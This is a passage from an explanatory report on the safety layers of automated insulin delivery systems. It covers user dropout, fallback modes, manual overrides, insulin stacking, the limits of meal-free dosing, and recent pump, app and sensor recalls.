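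Young people seem to have found it hardest to keep using the system. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that 30% of one group gave it up within six months, and quotes the researcher Cari Berget on the "perceived high workload". In 12-month results that Berget presented, 46 young people (49%) had stopped using the system. Sensor use also fell, from 78% in the first month to 55% in the twelfth. This matters for safety because a user without a sensor loses low-glucose alarms and suspend rules as well as the automation.

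Other groups did better. According to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019), nearly a fifth of first-time users at Boston Children's Hospital stopped using the system, mainly because of its technical demands. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children stopped using their hybrid closed loop, and average time in automated mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. The limbic reported on a US study of 276 people using the 670G. Over a year, use stayed stable at 79% among people aged 26 to 49 and 85% among those 60 and over, but it declined among under-18s and young adults, averaging 71%.

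None of these studies isolates the effect of the fallback rules. A user who cites "sensor issues" may mean that the sensor was inaccurate, that it hurt, or that it needed calibration too often. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* adds cost, discomfort and disappointed expectations to the reasons. It also notes that people with a higher HbA1c at the start tended to use the algorithm less. Better glucose control is therefore partly a cause of more time in Auto Mode as well as a result of it, because people who manage their diabetes well find it easier to do what the system requires.

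Still, the fallback rules very likely contributed, because the complaints closely match the design. Each of the 670G's triggers is reasonable by itself, but together they interrupted people several times a week.

### What the 780G changed

Medtronic came to a similar conclusion. Carlson and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, say that users gave frequent exits and calibration requests as reasons for stopping, and that Medtronic designed its next algorithm to reduce exits. The 780G uses that algorithm, and one of the changes is a longer time limit at maximum delivery.

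Carlson and colleagues tested the new algorithm in 157 people aged 14 to 75 for about three months. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in closed loop and exited it an average of 1.2 times a week, with a quarter of exits at night. Adolescents had 1.6 exits a week and adults 1.1. The most common causes were users turning the automation off and Safe Basal running out because users hadn't calibrated the sensor, each about 0.3 times a week. Expired sensors caused another 0.2 exits a week. Newer sensors for the 780G don't need routine calibration, which should prevent the exits caused by missed calibrations.

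Routine use produced similar figures. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who spent an average of 94.1% of the time in closed loop. They had 0.9 exits a week, and the system triggered 0.4 of these, or about one every two and a half weeks. Data of this kind may leave out people who stop using the system early, so the average may be somewhat too high. But the gap between 94% and the figures for the 670G is too large for this to explain fully.

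The best comparison is FLAIR, a randomized trial in which 113 adolescents and young adults used the 670G algorithm and a newer one for 12 weeks each. Carlson and colleagues report that time in range was 57% at the start, 63% with the 670G and 67% with the newer algorithm. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the newer algorithm also produced fewer alerts, with similar time in hypoglycemia. The newer algorithm also gives automatic correction boluses, so FLAIR can't show how much of the four-point gain came from staying in automation.

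Medtronic loosened its safeguards to achieve this, and any added risk is harder to measure. Nobody in Carlson and colleagues' trial had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis while using the full algorithm, but the trial covered only about 39 patient-years of such use, too few to reveal a small increase in rare harms. The change still seems worthwhile, because the old triggers did not protect people who had switched the system off.

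Designers of fallback systems should therefore count false triggers as a safety problem and test for them over months of ordinary use. A two-week trial with a nurse on call would probably have missed most of the 670G's difficulties. Time in automation is also an incomplete measure, because Auto Mode includes Safe Basal, in which the pump doesn't use the sensor. Similarly, FDA's figure of about 95% time in automation for Omnipod 5 does not show how much of that time, if any, was in the limited state.

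### When the basal rate is out of date

Falling back to the programmed basal rate works well only if that rate is still right, and after months of automation, the user may have had little reason to check it. In the Omnipod 5 pivotal trial, children's average basal insulin rose from 0.36 units per kilogram a day on their previous therapy to 0.47 with the system. For a child weighing 40 kilograms, that is an increase from 0.60 to 0.78 units per hour. If the clinic had left the old rate in the pump, eight hours in limited mode would leave the child about 1.5 units short. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the child's glucose could end up more than 70 mg/dL higher. Among adolescents and adults, average basal insulin hardly changed.

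The Cambridge trials found differences in the same direction. In *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, the closed loop delivered a median of 7.0 units of insulin overnight, compared with 6.0 in the control period. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, closed-loop users received more basal insulin and less bolus insulin than the control group, with no change in the total. So some of the extra basal insulin probably replaced correction boluses, and the old programmed rates may have been closer to correct than the difference suggests.

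A programmed rate that is too high is the more urgent danger. If someone has lost weight or spent the day hiking, the old rate may cause a low overnight, and a suspend rule cannot respond without sensor readings. This is a good argument for Omnipod 5's rule that limited mode may give less than the programmed rate but never more.

The 670G's Safe Basal avoids some of these problems by using the pump's own delivery history, but only for 90 minutes, after which the pump returns to the programmed rate. A history-based rate can also be wrong. Just after the infection in the earlier example, a rate based on the system's estimate of daily insulin would be about 40% too high. Using the lower of the programmed and history-based rates would reduce the risk of an overdose but give too little insulin more often. That is probably the right choice for an outage of an hour or two. In a longer outage, the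 user needs an alarm and a fingerstick, because no fixed rate can match insulin needs that keep changing.

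## The user as a source of override and error

When a fallback mode reaches its time limit, the user has to take over. Users can also step in at any other time to announce a meal, order extra insulin, change the glucose target, pause the pump or switch off the automation. They often know things the sensor can't measure, such as when they're about to eat. But they can also give insulin that the algorithm's limits would have blocked.

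### What users can change

The table compares five systems. Most of its details come from Moser and colleagues, and the Control-IQ target comes from *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* (Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues, 2023).

| System | Meal announcement | Extra correction dose | Usual target (mg/dL) | Setting for exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Grams of carbohydrate | Yes | A fixed range, 112.5–160 | Exercise mode |
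| Omnipod 5 | Grams of carbohydrate | Yes | 110–150, adjustable by time of day | Target of 150 for 1 to 24 hours |
| MiniMed 780G | Grams of carbohydrate | Only if the pump calculates that one is appropriate | 100, 110 or 120 | Target of 150, without automatic corrections |
| iLet | "Usual", "more" or "less" | No | 110, 120 or 130 | None |
| Open-source systems | Grams of carbohydrate, optional for some users | Yes | The user's choice | Temporary target |

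Users can pause or disconnect any of these pumps, and most of the systems also have a manual mode.

The iLet removes most of the user's choices. After a meal announcement, it immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates the meal needs, then adjusts delivery over the next few hours. Users can't order a correction, so they can't add one to insulin the algorithm has already given. But a user with information the pump lacks has only crude ways to act on it. Before exercise, the user can report a smaller meal, which halves the bolus, or suspend the pump. Moser and colleagues suggest that users suspend and disconnect the pump before eating a snack if they don't want it to respond. A user could still force a dose by announcing a meal and not eating it.

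It isn't clear that these restrictions make the iLet safer, since its pivotal trial couldn't establish how it affects the risk of severe hypoglycemia.

### When overriding helps

Exercise is the clearest case for an override because only the user can plan for it. Moser and colleagues recommend raising the glucose target one to two hours before any activity likely to lower glucose. Raising it when exercise starts is less effective because insulin already under the skin keeps acting. If the activity comes within two hours of a meal, they also recommend cutting the meal bolus by 25–33%.

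If the user prepares for exercise by taking a smaller bolus or eating a snack without first raising the glucose target, glucose rises and the algorithm responds with more insulin. That insulin then acts during the exercise and undoes the user's override.

Moser and colleagues describe a 12-week trial in which 56 adults announced exercise to Diabeloop's DBLG1 system at least 30 minutes beforehand. Their glucose was below 54 mg/dL about 2% of the time, both on days with exercise and on days without it. On the system's advice, they also ate more carbohydrate to prevent lows on exercise days (41 grams, compared with 22). The combination seems to have prevented additional lows, but the food may have helped as much as the announcement.

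An override is also useful when the user knows that the sensor is wrong. If the sensor shows 250 mg/dL and a fingerstick shows 90, the algorithm may deliver insulin to correct 160 mg/dL of glucose that isn't there. At 50 mg/dL per unit, that is 3.2 units of unneeded insulin, which the user can prevent by switching to manual mode. A blocked infusion set causes the opposite problem, because the software has counted insulin that never reached the body. Moser and colleagues advise against manual corrections in CamAPS FX's automatic mode except in situations such as a blocked set.

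CamAPS FX also has two limited overrides. "Boost" makes the algorithm assume the user needs about 35% more insulin, and "Ease-off" raises the target and reduces delivery. The algorithm still responds to glucose in both modes. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a year of data from 7,464 users.

| | Boost | Ease-off | Neither |
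|---|---|---|---|
| Median uses per week | 4.3 | 2.4 | – |
| Median length of use | 65 minutes | 82 minutes | – |
| Mean glucose at the start | 229 mg/dL | 114 mg/dL | – |
| Median time below 70 mg/dL | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.1% |

The high figure for Ease-off probably reflects when people use it, which is when they expect to go low. The reassuring figure for Boost is less informative than it looks, because a typical use lasts about an hour but insulin takes 75 to 90 minutes to reach its peak effect. Most lows that Boost caused would begin after it ended and be counted under "neither". The serious events are better evidence. One person had severe hypoglycemia with Boost on, shortly after taking too large a manual correction, and one had ketoacidosis with Ease-off on, after an infusion set failed. Royston and colleagues attributed neither event to the feature in use.

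### Manual doses on top of automatic ones

Taking a second dose of insulin before the first has finished working is called stacking. It is an old problem with injections, and automation makes accidental stacking easier because the user may never have seen the earlier dose. According to *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, a manual correction on top of the algorithm's response to high glucose is likely to cause hypoglycemia.

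Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110 and one unit lowers glucose by 50. The user calculates a correction of 2.8 units. But the algorithm has been raising the basal rate for the past 90 minutes, and 1.5 units of that extra insulin have yet to act. Together, the 4.3 units could lower glucose by 215 mg/dL, to 35. The algorithm will stop the pump once it predicts a low, but at a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, withholding 1.5 units takes an hour and a half.

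The display may not warn users how much insulin is already active. Moser and colleagues report that the "active insulin" shown by CamAPS FX and the 780G leaves out automatic basal insulin, whereas Omnipod 5 counts all the insulin the system delivers. CamAPS FX users can see more complete information by turning the phone sideways, but few people would think to do that while worrying about a high reading.

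*Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that continuous glucose readings may encourage users to stack insulin doses, since they see every rise and may get an alert about it. Dose calculators that subtract insulin on board should help, but a meta-analysis of six small studies cited in the review found only a non-significant reduction in lows.

The algorithm's limits can encourage insulin stacking, because users who need more insulin than the limits allow have to deliver the rest manually. A tighter limit can therefore shift risk from doses the software checks to doses it doesn't.

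Most manual dosing is still beneficial. In *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop*, a retrospective analysis, people with well-controlled diabetes gave themselves boluses more often than people with poorer control. More bolusing was associated with more time in the target range and no more time below it. People who bolus often may just be more careful, but the finding is a reason not to remove manual dosing for everyone.

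### Invented carbohydrates

When a system withholds a correction, users can often get the insulin by reporting food they haven't eaten. On the 780G, a user asks for a correction by requesting a bolus with zero carbohydrates, and the pump determines whether to give one. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a dissatisfied user may then enter an adjusted amount of carbohydrate, though the manufacturer doesn't recommend this.

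Reporting an imaginary meal gets around a limit on automatic insulin delivery. The same review reports that the 780G's automatic corrections can total at most 8% of the daily dose in 45 minutes, or 3.2 units for someone who uses 40 units a day. If that person needs 1 unit per 10 grams and reports an imaginary 60-gram meal, the pump may give 6 units at once. The false entry also stays in the record, so systems that use announced carbohydrates in their predictions will predict a rise in glucose and may keep adding insulin. Some users want this effect. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman using AndroidAPS describes entering "fake carbs" to make the system more aggressive when her insulin needs rise.

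Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, compared pump entries with food diaries for 29 people aged 5 to 22. After six months on the 780G, participants announced an average of 230 grams of carbohydrate a day to the pump but recorded eating 184 grams. The researchers speculate that users entered food they hadn't eaten to correct high glucose after forgotten meal doses. That is plausible, but people also leave food out of diaries. The baseline figures of 119 grams announced and 187 grams eaten are also odd, and the researchers treat them as similar.

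Some clinicians recommend entering more carbohydrates than the patient will eat. The 780G reduces a meal bolus when it predicts a low, and users can't turn this feature off. An Italian expert statement, *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, finds that the feature often leaves glucose too high after meals and suggests adding 10–70% to the carbohydrate entry to get around it. For a 50-gram meal, adding 40% would raise a 5-unit bolus to 7 units. The advice may be sensible for a closely supervised pregnant patient, but specialists are teaching patients to defeat a safety feature because it can't be adjusted. For Control-IQ, the same statement advises against relying on invented carbohydrates and recommends manual corrections no more often than every two to three hours.

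### Missed meal doses

Users often forget a meal dose, but with a closed loop this is usually a milder error than taking too much insulin. Coutant and colleagues examined 6,817 days of data from 60 children aged 6 to 12, who used an ordinary pump with a sensor and then Control-IQ. The table shows their estimated time in range.

| Meal doses missed that day | Ordinary pump and sensor | Control-IQ, day and night |
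|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 67.3% |
| One | 49.5% | 64.8% |
| Two or more | 45.4% | 62.3% |

Even on days with two or more missed doses, the children on Control-IQ did better than they had on the ordinary pump with no missed doses. None of them had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis while using the closed loop. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* describes a similar pattern in adults who skipped the bolus for a lunch of about 48 grams. Their glucose peaked at an average of 243 mg/dL, compared with 180 after a full bolus, but they spent no more time below 70.

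However, the share of days on which the children missed at least one dose rose from 12% on the ordinary pump to 22% after 72 weeks with the closed loop. Coutant and colleagues suggest that families may have relaxed because the system compensated for missed doses, though the children were also more than a year older by then. Short trials could easily miss this change. The researchers didn't use their two-week run-in as the baseline because the children had missed almost no doses during it.

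Children spent 59% of the time in range on days with two or more badly judged doses, slightly less than on days with two or more missed doses. Coutant and colleagues attribute this to a safety rule. For 60 minutes after a meal bolus, the algorithm keeps the basal rate at its programmed level so that it doesn't add insulin to a bolus that is still taking effect. If the child misses the bolus, the rule doesn't apply and the algorithm can respond immediately. The explanation makes sense, but the comparison is weak because the researchers classed a dose as badly judged if it was late or if glucose exceeded 200 mg/dL within the hour, so the results on those days were bound to look bad.

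### Alarms and the last line of defense

Designers often rely on alarms to get the user to intervene when other safeguards fail. *Advancements in Insulin Pumps* lists alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to frequent alarms, among the burdens of current systems. Good measurements of how often people wake to glucose alarms seem scarce, but ASPIRE In-Home provides indirect evidence. Although most nighttime suspensions in that trial were short, more than 1,400 lasted the full two hours despite the alarm. Some of those users may have woken, eaten something and left the pump suspended, but many presumably slept through the alarm.

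Compulsory alarms are only a partial answer. Users of Dexcom's glucose sensors can't disable the urgent alert at 55 mg/dL, though they can make it more discreet. At a 2026 diabetes technology conference, the endocrinologist Chantal Mathieu suggested that future systems might let people switch low alarms off, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026). This may be less reckless than it sounds, because an alarm protects only people who keep wearing the sensor, and many MiniMed 670G users gave up on a system that interrupted them too often.

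People also need to know what to do once they are awake. The same report describes a survey of 1,419 American adults who owned ketone tests. About a fifth weren't confident they could interpret the results, and this group was half as likely as the others to test in every situation that could indicate ketoacidosis.

The user is a reasonable safeguard against a slow problem in the daytime. An alert adult with a loose cannula has several hours to notice rising glucose, check for ketones and replace the infusion set. During severe hypoglycemia, however, the user may be unable to respond well even before losing consciousness, because judgment deteriorates as glucose falls, and someone who lives alone has nobody to step in. British hospital guidelines, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, warn staff not to treat a low just by suspending the pump, because that works too slowly.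 If an incapacitated patient's glucose stays low despite treatment, staff should remove the pump and cannula, then restart insulin after recovery to prevent ketoacidosis.

For young children, the final safeguard is a caregiver. In Royston and colleagues' data, caregivers of 1- to 6-year-olds used Boost a median of 6.2 times a week, more often than users in any other age group. But caregivers can't always be there. In Coutant and colleagues' study, 42% of the missed doses were for the afternoon snack, possibly because parents were less likely to be around.

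Even an attentive person may not prevent an excessive dose. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* describes a trial in which a system detected meals and proposed boluses, which participants or clinicians could change. They changed the bolus after 54.5% of correct detections, increasing it in all but one case. Most of the changes were small, and the proposed doses may have been reasonable, but the trial provides little evidence that human review would stop a dangerous dose.

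### Removing meal announcements

UVA Health notes that automated systems work best overnight, when users are not eating or exercising. This is fortunate because users are least able to help then. Systems that dose for unannounced meals could reduce this overnight advantage, because they must be allowed to give much larger doses on their own.

One such system is Vivera, an algorithm from MiniMed, the diabetes business that Medtronic has spun off. According to Close Concerns, when glucose rises as if after a meal, the algorithm estimates how much carbohydrate the user has eaten without insulin to cover it. It then gives the largest bolus that keeps glucose near its target in a four-hour prediction. Users can still announce meals.

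Bellini summarizes the first human trial, in which 24 adults used Vivera for three consecutive three-week phases. Close Concerns reports results from a similar study of 13 people aged 8 to 17, one of whom missed the phase without announcements.

| Meal announcements | Time in range, adults | Time in range, ages 8–17 |
|---|---|---|
| All meals | 82.3% | 74% |
| None | 73.8% | 65% |
| At will | 76.7% | 68% |

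Without meal announcements, the adults' time in range was 8.5 percentage points lower, or about two hours less a day. They spent only 0.2–0.3% of the time below 54 mg/dL in each phase, and neither study had a serious adverse event related to the device. In interim results from 14 of the adults, those who could choose whether to announce meals announced about two a day instead of four.

These are good results for a first trial, but they come from people with unusually well-controlled diabetes. The adults had an average HbA1c of 6.9% and had spent about 83% of the time in range on the 780G. The phases also came in a fixed order, so the algorithm had already adapted to each person before the announcements stopped. Most importantly, the adults spent only about 1.4 patient-years without announcements. Although none had a severe low in that time, the true rate could still be around 200 per 100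 patient-years, so the trial provides almost no information about rare harms. MedTech Dive reports that a pivotal trial has begun and that Insulet hopes to launch a fully closed-loop system in 2028.

The University of Virginia's AIDANET system puts a neural network inside the control algorithm but keeps the core safety protections of existing systems. Close Concerns reports that 34 people used it for a week without meal boluses after five supervised days in a hotel. Their mean glucose met the trial's standard, which allowed it to be up to 10 mg/dL higher than in a week on their usual hybrid system.

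In October 2026, the charity Breakthrough T1D published a consensus definition of a fully closed-loop system. As Bellini describes it, such a system must work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity and keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. It must also meet standards for quality of life in a representative group of users. The classes depend on time in tight range, the share of time between 70 and 140 mg/dL:

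- Class 3 requires more than 50%, roughly equivalent to 70% in the usual range.
- Class 2 requires more than 70%.
- Class 1 requires more than 90%.
- Class 1a adds 30 minutes of moderate exercise with no time below 54 mg/dL.

By that rough equivalence, Vivera without announcements would reach Class 3 on glucose for the adults but not for the younger group.

The exercise test applies only to Class 1a because it is "somewhat aspirational", according to HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). A system could therefore count as fully closed-loop without evidence that unannounced exercise is safe for its users. The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because participants start with glucose in the tight range and no carbohydrate in the previous two hours, which keeps insulin on board low. A walk an hour after dinner would be harder,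 especially for a system that had just given a large automatic bolus.

Some people will still want to bolus for meals, according to the consensus reported in HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026). Boris Kovatchev, a co-author of the consensus, argues in UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) for systems that learn from the user as well as from data. On this view, the user should remain a partner even if full automation becomes possible.

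### What has to replace the announcement

A meal announcement lets insulin start working sooner, but it matters more for safety as evidence of food that doesn't depend on the sensor. Suppose a sleeping user who has been lying on the sensor rolls over at 3 a.m., and its readings climb from 70 to 130 mg/dL in 15 minutes. If the software mistakes this for a 40-gram meal, it might give 4 units, enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, and a prediction that starts from the same faulty readings can't be relied on to catch the mistake. A hybrid system might add some insulin in response to the rise, but it wouldn't give a meal bolus, because nobody announced a meal.

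Waiting for more readings would help, but it would delay the response to real meals. In a simulation described in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, a detector took 40 minutes to recognize a meal, but virtual patients still spent 83% of the time in range with it, compared with 53% without it. A lower maximum for automatic boluses at night would also help. It would undertreat a real midnight snack, but the studies of missed doses suggest that this usually means a few hours of high glucose, which is much less dangerous than 4 units of insulin without food.

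User announcements of exercise are harder to replace. In a talk reported by Close Concerns, Rayhan Lal, who works on open-source systems, called exercise the greatest remaining challenge, partly because motion sensors may not capture its intensity. Even if a system detected exercise the moment it began, it would be one to two hours too late to reduce the insulin already on board. An insulin-only system would have to dose more cautiously all day or still rely on the user to eat. A system that also delivers glucagon could raise glucose itself, and the consensus allows for such designs.

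Users will also have to keep watching for failed infusion sets, and Bellini expects clinicians to keep teaching them to do so. Dexcom is developing a sensor that measures both ketones and glucose, which could partly replace this monitoring.

Simpler meal announcements may be a better compromise than no announcements. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a randomized trial of the 780G in which adolescents who chose from three preset meal sizes spent 73.5% of the time in range, compared with 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrates. A system could also ask for confirmation only before an unusually large automatic bolus, and give a smaller one if the user doesn't answer, for example because they are asleep.

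## What recalls reveal about the safety layers

Clinical trials are too small to expose most rare device faults, so much of the public evidence about these faults comes from recalls. In the United States, a recall can mean removing a medical device from use or correcting it while people keep using it. The correction may be a software update or just a new warning in the user guide.

RecallCheck's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System, iOS Application* summarizes the FDA's three recall classes. A Class I fault has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. With a Class II fault, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. A Class III fault is unlikely to harm anyone. The class reflects how dangerous a fault is to someone who encounters it, regardless of how many devices are affected.

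Few recent recalls involve a failure in the dosing calculation. Most involve failures in the parts around it, including some of the safeguards.

### Dosing software

Two recalls in 2025 concerned Control-IQ+, the newer version of Tandem's algorithm. The first, in February, was about gaps in the sensor data. When the pump temporarily loses contact with the sensor, the software estimates the trend across the gap from the readings on either side. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), version 7.9 did this incorrectly if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, and the pump could then give too much or too little insulin.

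Suppose glucose is 270 mg/dL before a 20-minute gap and 230 after it. The correct trend is a fall of 2 mg/dL a minute. If the software calculated a rise, it could add insulin while glucose was already falling quickly.

The recall covered only 63 pumps. Tandem telephoned the customers the next day and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, which left the pumps delivering their programmed rates. This fix was available immediately because the pumps could run without the faulty software. The fault also shows that engineers need to test how a system resumes after losing the signal as carefully as they test the fallback itself, because a system can operate safely during the gap and then malfunction when the readings return.

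The second recall began in August 2025. It covered pumps running software version 7.9.0.1 or 7.10.1 with Dexcom's G7 sensor because they could give an "unexpected automatic insulin correction bolus", according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the FDA's record. PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology, Control-IQ+ technology* lists 122,958 units. The FDA's stated reason doesn't include what triggered the bolus, and the record lists no injuries.

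The usual rule for these boluses suggests how much harm a wrong prediction could do. According to Dexcom, when Control-IQ+ predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, it calculates the correction needed to reach 110 and delivers 60% of it. If the software wrongly predicted 260 for a user whose correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, it would calculate 3 units and deliver 1.8. If the user's glucose was actually 120, that dose could lower it to 30.

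The 60% rule and the limit of one automatic correction an hour would make such an error smaller, assuming both still worked. But neither checks whether the user needs a correction.

The FDA classified the recall of 63 pumps as Class I and the recall of almost 123,000 as Class II. That may be because the first fault could deliver too much or too little insulin when glucose was very high, whereas the second produced a single bolus of limited size. If so, the limits on automatic boluses made the error less dangerous even though they couldn't prevent it.

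### Dose entry and instructions

Users can order much larger boluses than the algorithm is allowed to give by itself, so a fault in the dose-entry screen can be more dangerous than a fault in the algorithm. In 2023, Insulet recalled the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones because its bolus calculator ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* gives two examples. Typing ".2" for 0.2 units would make the app display 2 units, and typing ".20" could make it display 20. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no deaths.

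The app delivered the wrong dose only if the user confirmed it. The amount appeared on the calculator screen, on a confirmation screen and again during delivery. In a letter to customers, reproduced in FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024), Insulet reminded them that the app "will always deliver the amount you confirm". Two injuries among nearly 29,000 devices could mean that most people noticed the wrong number or that few people left out the leading zero.

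Caregivers of small children are the people most likely to order doses of less than 1 unit. Suppose a toddler's basal rate is 0.2 units per hour, and a parent confirms 2 units instead of 0.2. Even if the algorithm stops the pump immediately, it needs nine hours to withhold the extra 1.8 units, so the child has to eat or receive glucagon. A maximum bolus size would probably stop a dose of 20 units, but it would stop 2 units only if someone had set it for a very small child.

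Insulet released a corrected app on December 7, 2023, and the old version would stop working on December 20. A compulsory update is a strong remedy because it doesn't depend on everyone reading a letter. But in May 2025, Insulet recalled the iPhone app for a similar fault. It did not recognize a comma as a decimal separator, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). On a phone set to a region that writes decimals with a comma, 0.1 units could become 1 unit. The app had 122,823 downloads and about 80,000 active users.

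A third fault followed in September 2025. A digit could appear twice if a user held down an entry field to magnify it while typing a number, according to ItsRecalled's *Insulet Corporation recalls The failure occurs if a user on the Omnipod*.

All three faults can turn a small number into one about ten times as large. Each fix to how the app reads the keyboard deals with only one cause. A separate check could compare the typed dose with the calculator's latest suggestion and prompt the user to confirm any tenfold difference, whatever caused it. Some users would find the prompt annoying, but few people deliberately take ten times the suggested dose.

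Errors in user instructions can also make a system unsafe. In its Czech user guide, Tandem told people to check that the infusion set was connected to the body when they should have checked that it was disconnected. Following the guide could lead to unintended insulin delivery, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology* (2026). The recall covered 1,380 units, and Tandem told users to throw the guide away and use a corrected one. No limit on the algorithm would help, because the error is in the procedure users follow to stay safe.

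### Safety checks that stopped insulin

Pumps test their own parts and stop if a test fails, which engineers call a fail-stop design. As with a suspend rule, the drawback is that a pump can safely stay off for only a limited time. In the four recalls below, a check stopped insulin because of a false alarm or a fault outside the parts that deliver it.

| Pump and start of recall | What stopped the insulin | Reported harm |
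|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:slim X2, July 2025 | Wiring fault in the speaker | 59 injuries |
| Tandem Mobi, October 2025 | False fault in the vibration motor | 4 serious injuries |
| MiniMed 780G, November 2025 | Timing and communication errors in the processors | None listed |
| Tandem Mobi, November 2026 | False alarms for blocked insulin flow | 1,248 serious injuries |

The three Tandem recalls had no reported deaths. The t:slim X2 count comes from FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for faulty speaker wiring, and the October 2025 count from its *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi. The 780G entry comes from PlainRecalls' *MiniMed 780G Insulin Pump*, and the newest entry from Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the FDA's announcement.

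The October 2025 recall involved the Mobi's vibration motor, which helps alert the user, rather than the motor that pushes insulin. The pump's software monitors the electric current through the vibration motor. When the software wrongly found the current out of range, it triggered an error called Malfunction 12. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and became inoperable. It also cut its connections to the glucose sensor and the phone app, so users lost the pump's glucose readings when they most needed them. MedTech Dive reports that the fault affected more than 17,700 pumps. Tandem corrected it with a software update that users could install from their phones.

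The Mobi could still sound an alarm, so continuing the programmed basal rate for several hours with a loud alarm would probably have been safer than delivering no insulin. Stopping a pump can be justified when it cannot alert its user, because the alarm is often the last safeguard against low blood glucose.

The t:slim X2 had a fault in its speaker wiring. In response, the pump permanently stopped delivering insulin, but the faulty speaker was the part that should have sounded the alarm. The FDA advised users to turn on notifications in the phone app and keep a backup method of insulin delivery ready. Tandem planned an update that would detect a failing speaker earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. This seems a better design because vibration still works when the speaker fails.

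A device that keeps running without sound is also dangerous. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) describes a Class I recall of Dexcom receivers, the handheld displays for its sensors, because a speaker problem could keep them from sounding an alert when glucose was dangerously high or low. Class I is the most serious class, and it also covered the fault in another company's device that stopped when its speaker failed. A pump or receiver needs a second way to alert the user, and a pump also needs a reduced mode that keeps some insulin flowing.

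The 780G recall covered 577 pumps with software version 6.60. A problem with timing and communication between processors could trigger either of two pump errors, both of which suspended insulin delivery. Suspending insulin is easier to defend here than for a vibration motor problem, because a pump whose processors can't communicate properly might deliver the wrong dose. Even so, the FDA put this recall in Class II. Another recall followed in January 2026 over three defects in versions 6.60 to 6.62 that could make the pump deliver too much insulin, too little or none.

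The recall with the most reported injuries involves the occlusion alarm, a necessary check that warns when something is blocking the flow of insulin, usually in the tubing or cannula. Some Tandem Mobi pumps raised this alarm when nothing was blocked, then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem is removing certain pumps and has given the owners of all the others new instructions. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) dates the recall to November 11 and lists it as Class I.

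If the alarm sounds at 11 p.m. and the user sleeps until 7 a.m., the pump is off for eight hours, long enough on average for ketones to reach a moderately raised level. Earlier pumps' suspend rules had a two-hour limit, but the Mobi's occlusion response had no equivalent.

An automatic restart is harder to design for a blockage than for low glucose, because insulin trapped behind a real blockage may enter the body all at once when the blockage clears. Even so, the pump could retry a very small dose after a few minutes and resume if the pressure is normal. A less sensitive alarm would also cause fewer false stops, but it would miss more infusion-set failures, and Bequette and colleagues noted that pressure alarms already miss many of them.

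Software outside the pump can also stop it. In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which shows pump data on the phone. The app could get stuck in a cycle of excessive Bluetooth communication, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down, according to Drug Delivery Business. The recall covered 85,863 devices. The first corrected version came out in March, but some users still had the problem, and the FDA gives August 20 as the release date of the version meant to fix it.

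This case shows how hard it is to isolate a safety layer from the rest of a system. The app could do harm without sending a wrong dose, simply by draining the battery that the dosing algorithm, the suspend rule and the alarms all depended on.

### Faulty readings from a shared sensor

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about 3 million sensors in the United States. Abbott told users to check their serial numbers, stop using any faulty sensor and request a free replacement. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that were possibly linked to the fault. These totals include people who dosed by hand, who may skip insulin or eat sugar they don't need when a reading is falsely low.

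In an artificial pancreas, the software makes the same mistake automatically. The table shows two invented cases, with the low limit at 70 mg/dL.

| Layer | True glucose 200, sensor shows 65 | True glucose 90, sensor shows 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing algorithm | Cuts insulin | Adds insulin |
| Suspend rule | Stops the pump | Does nothing |
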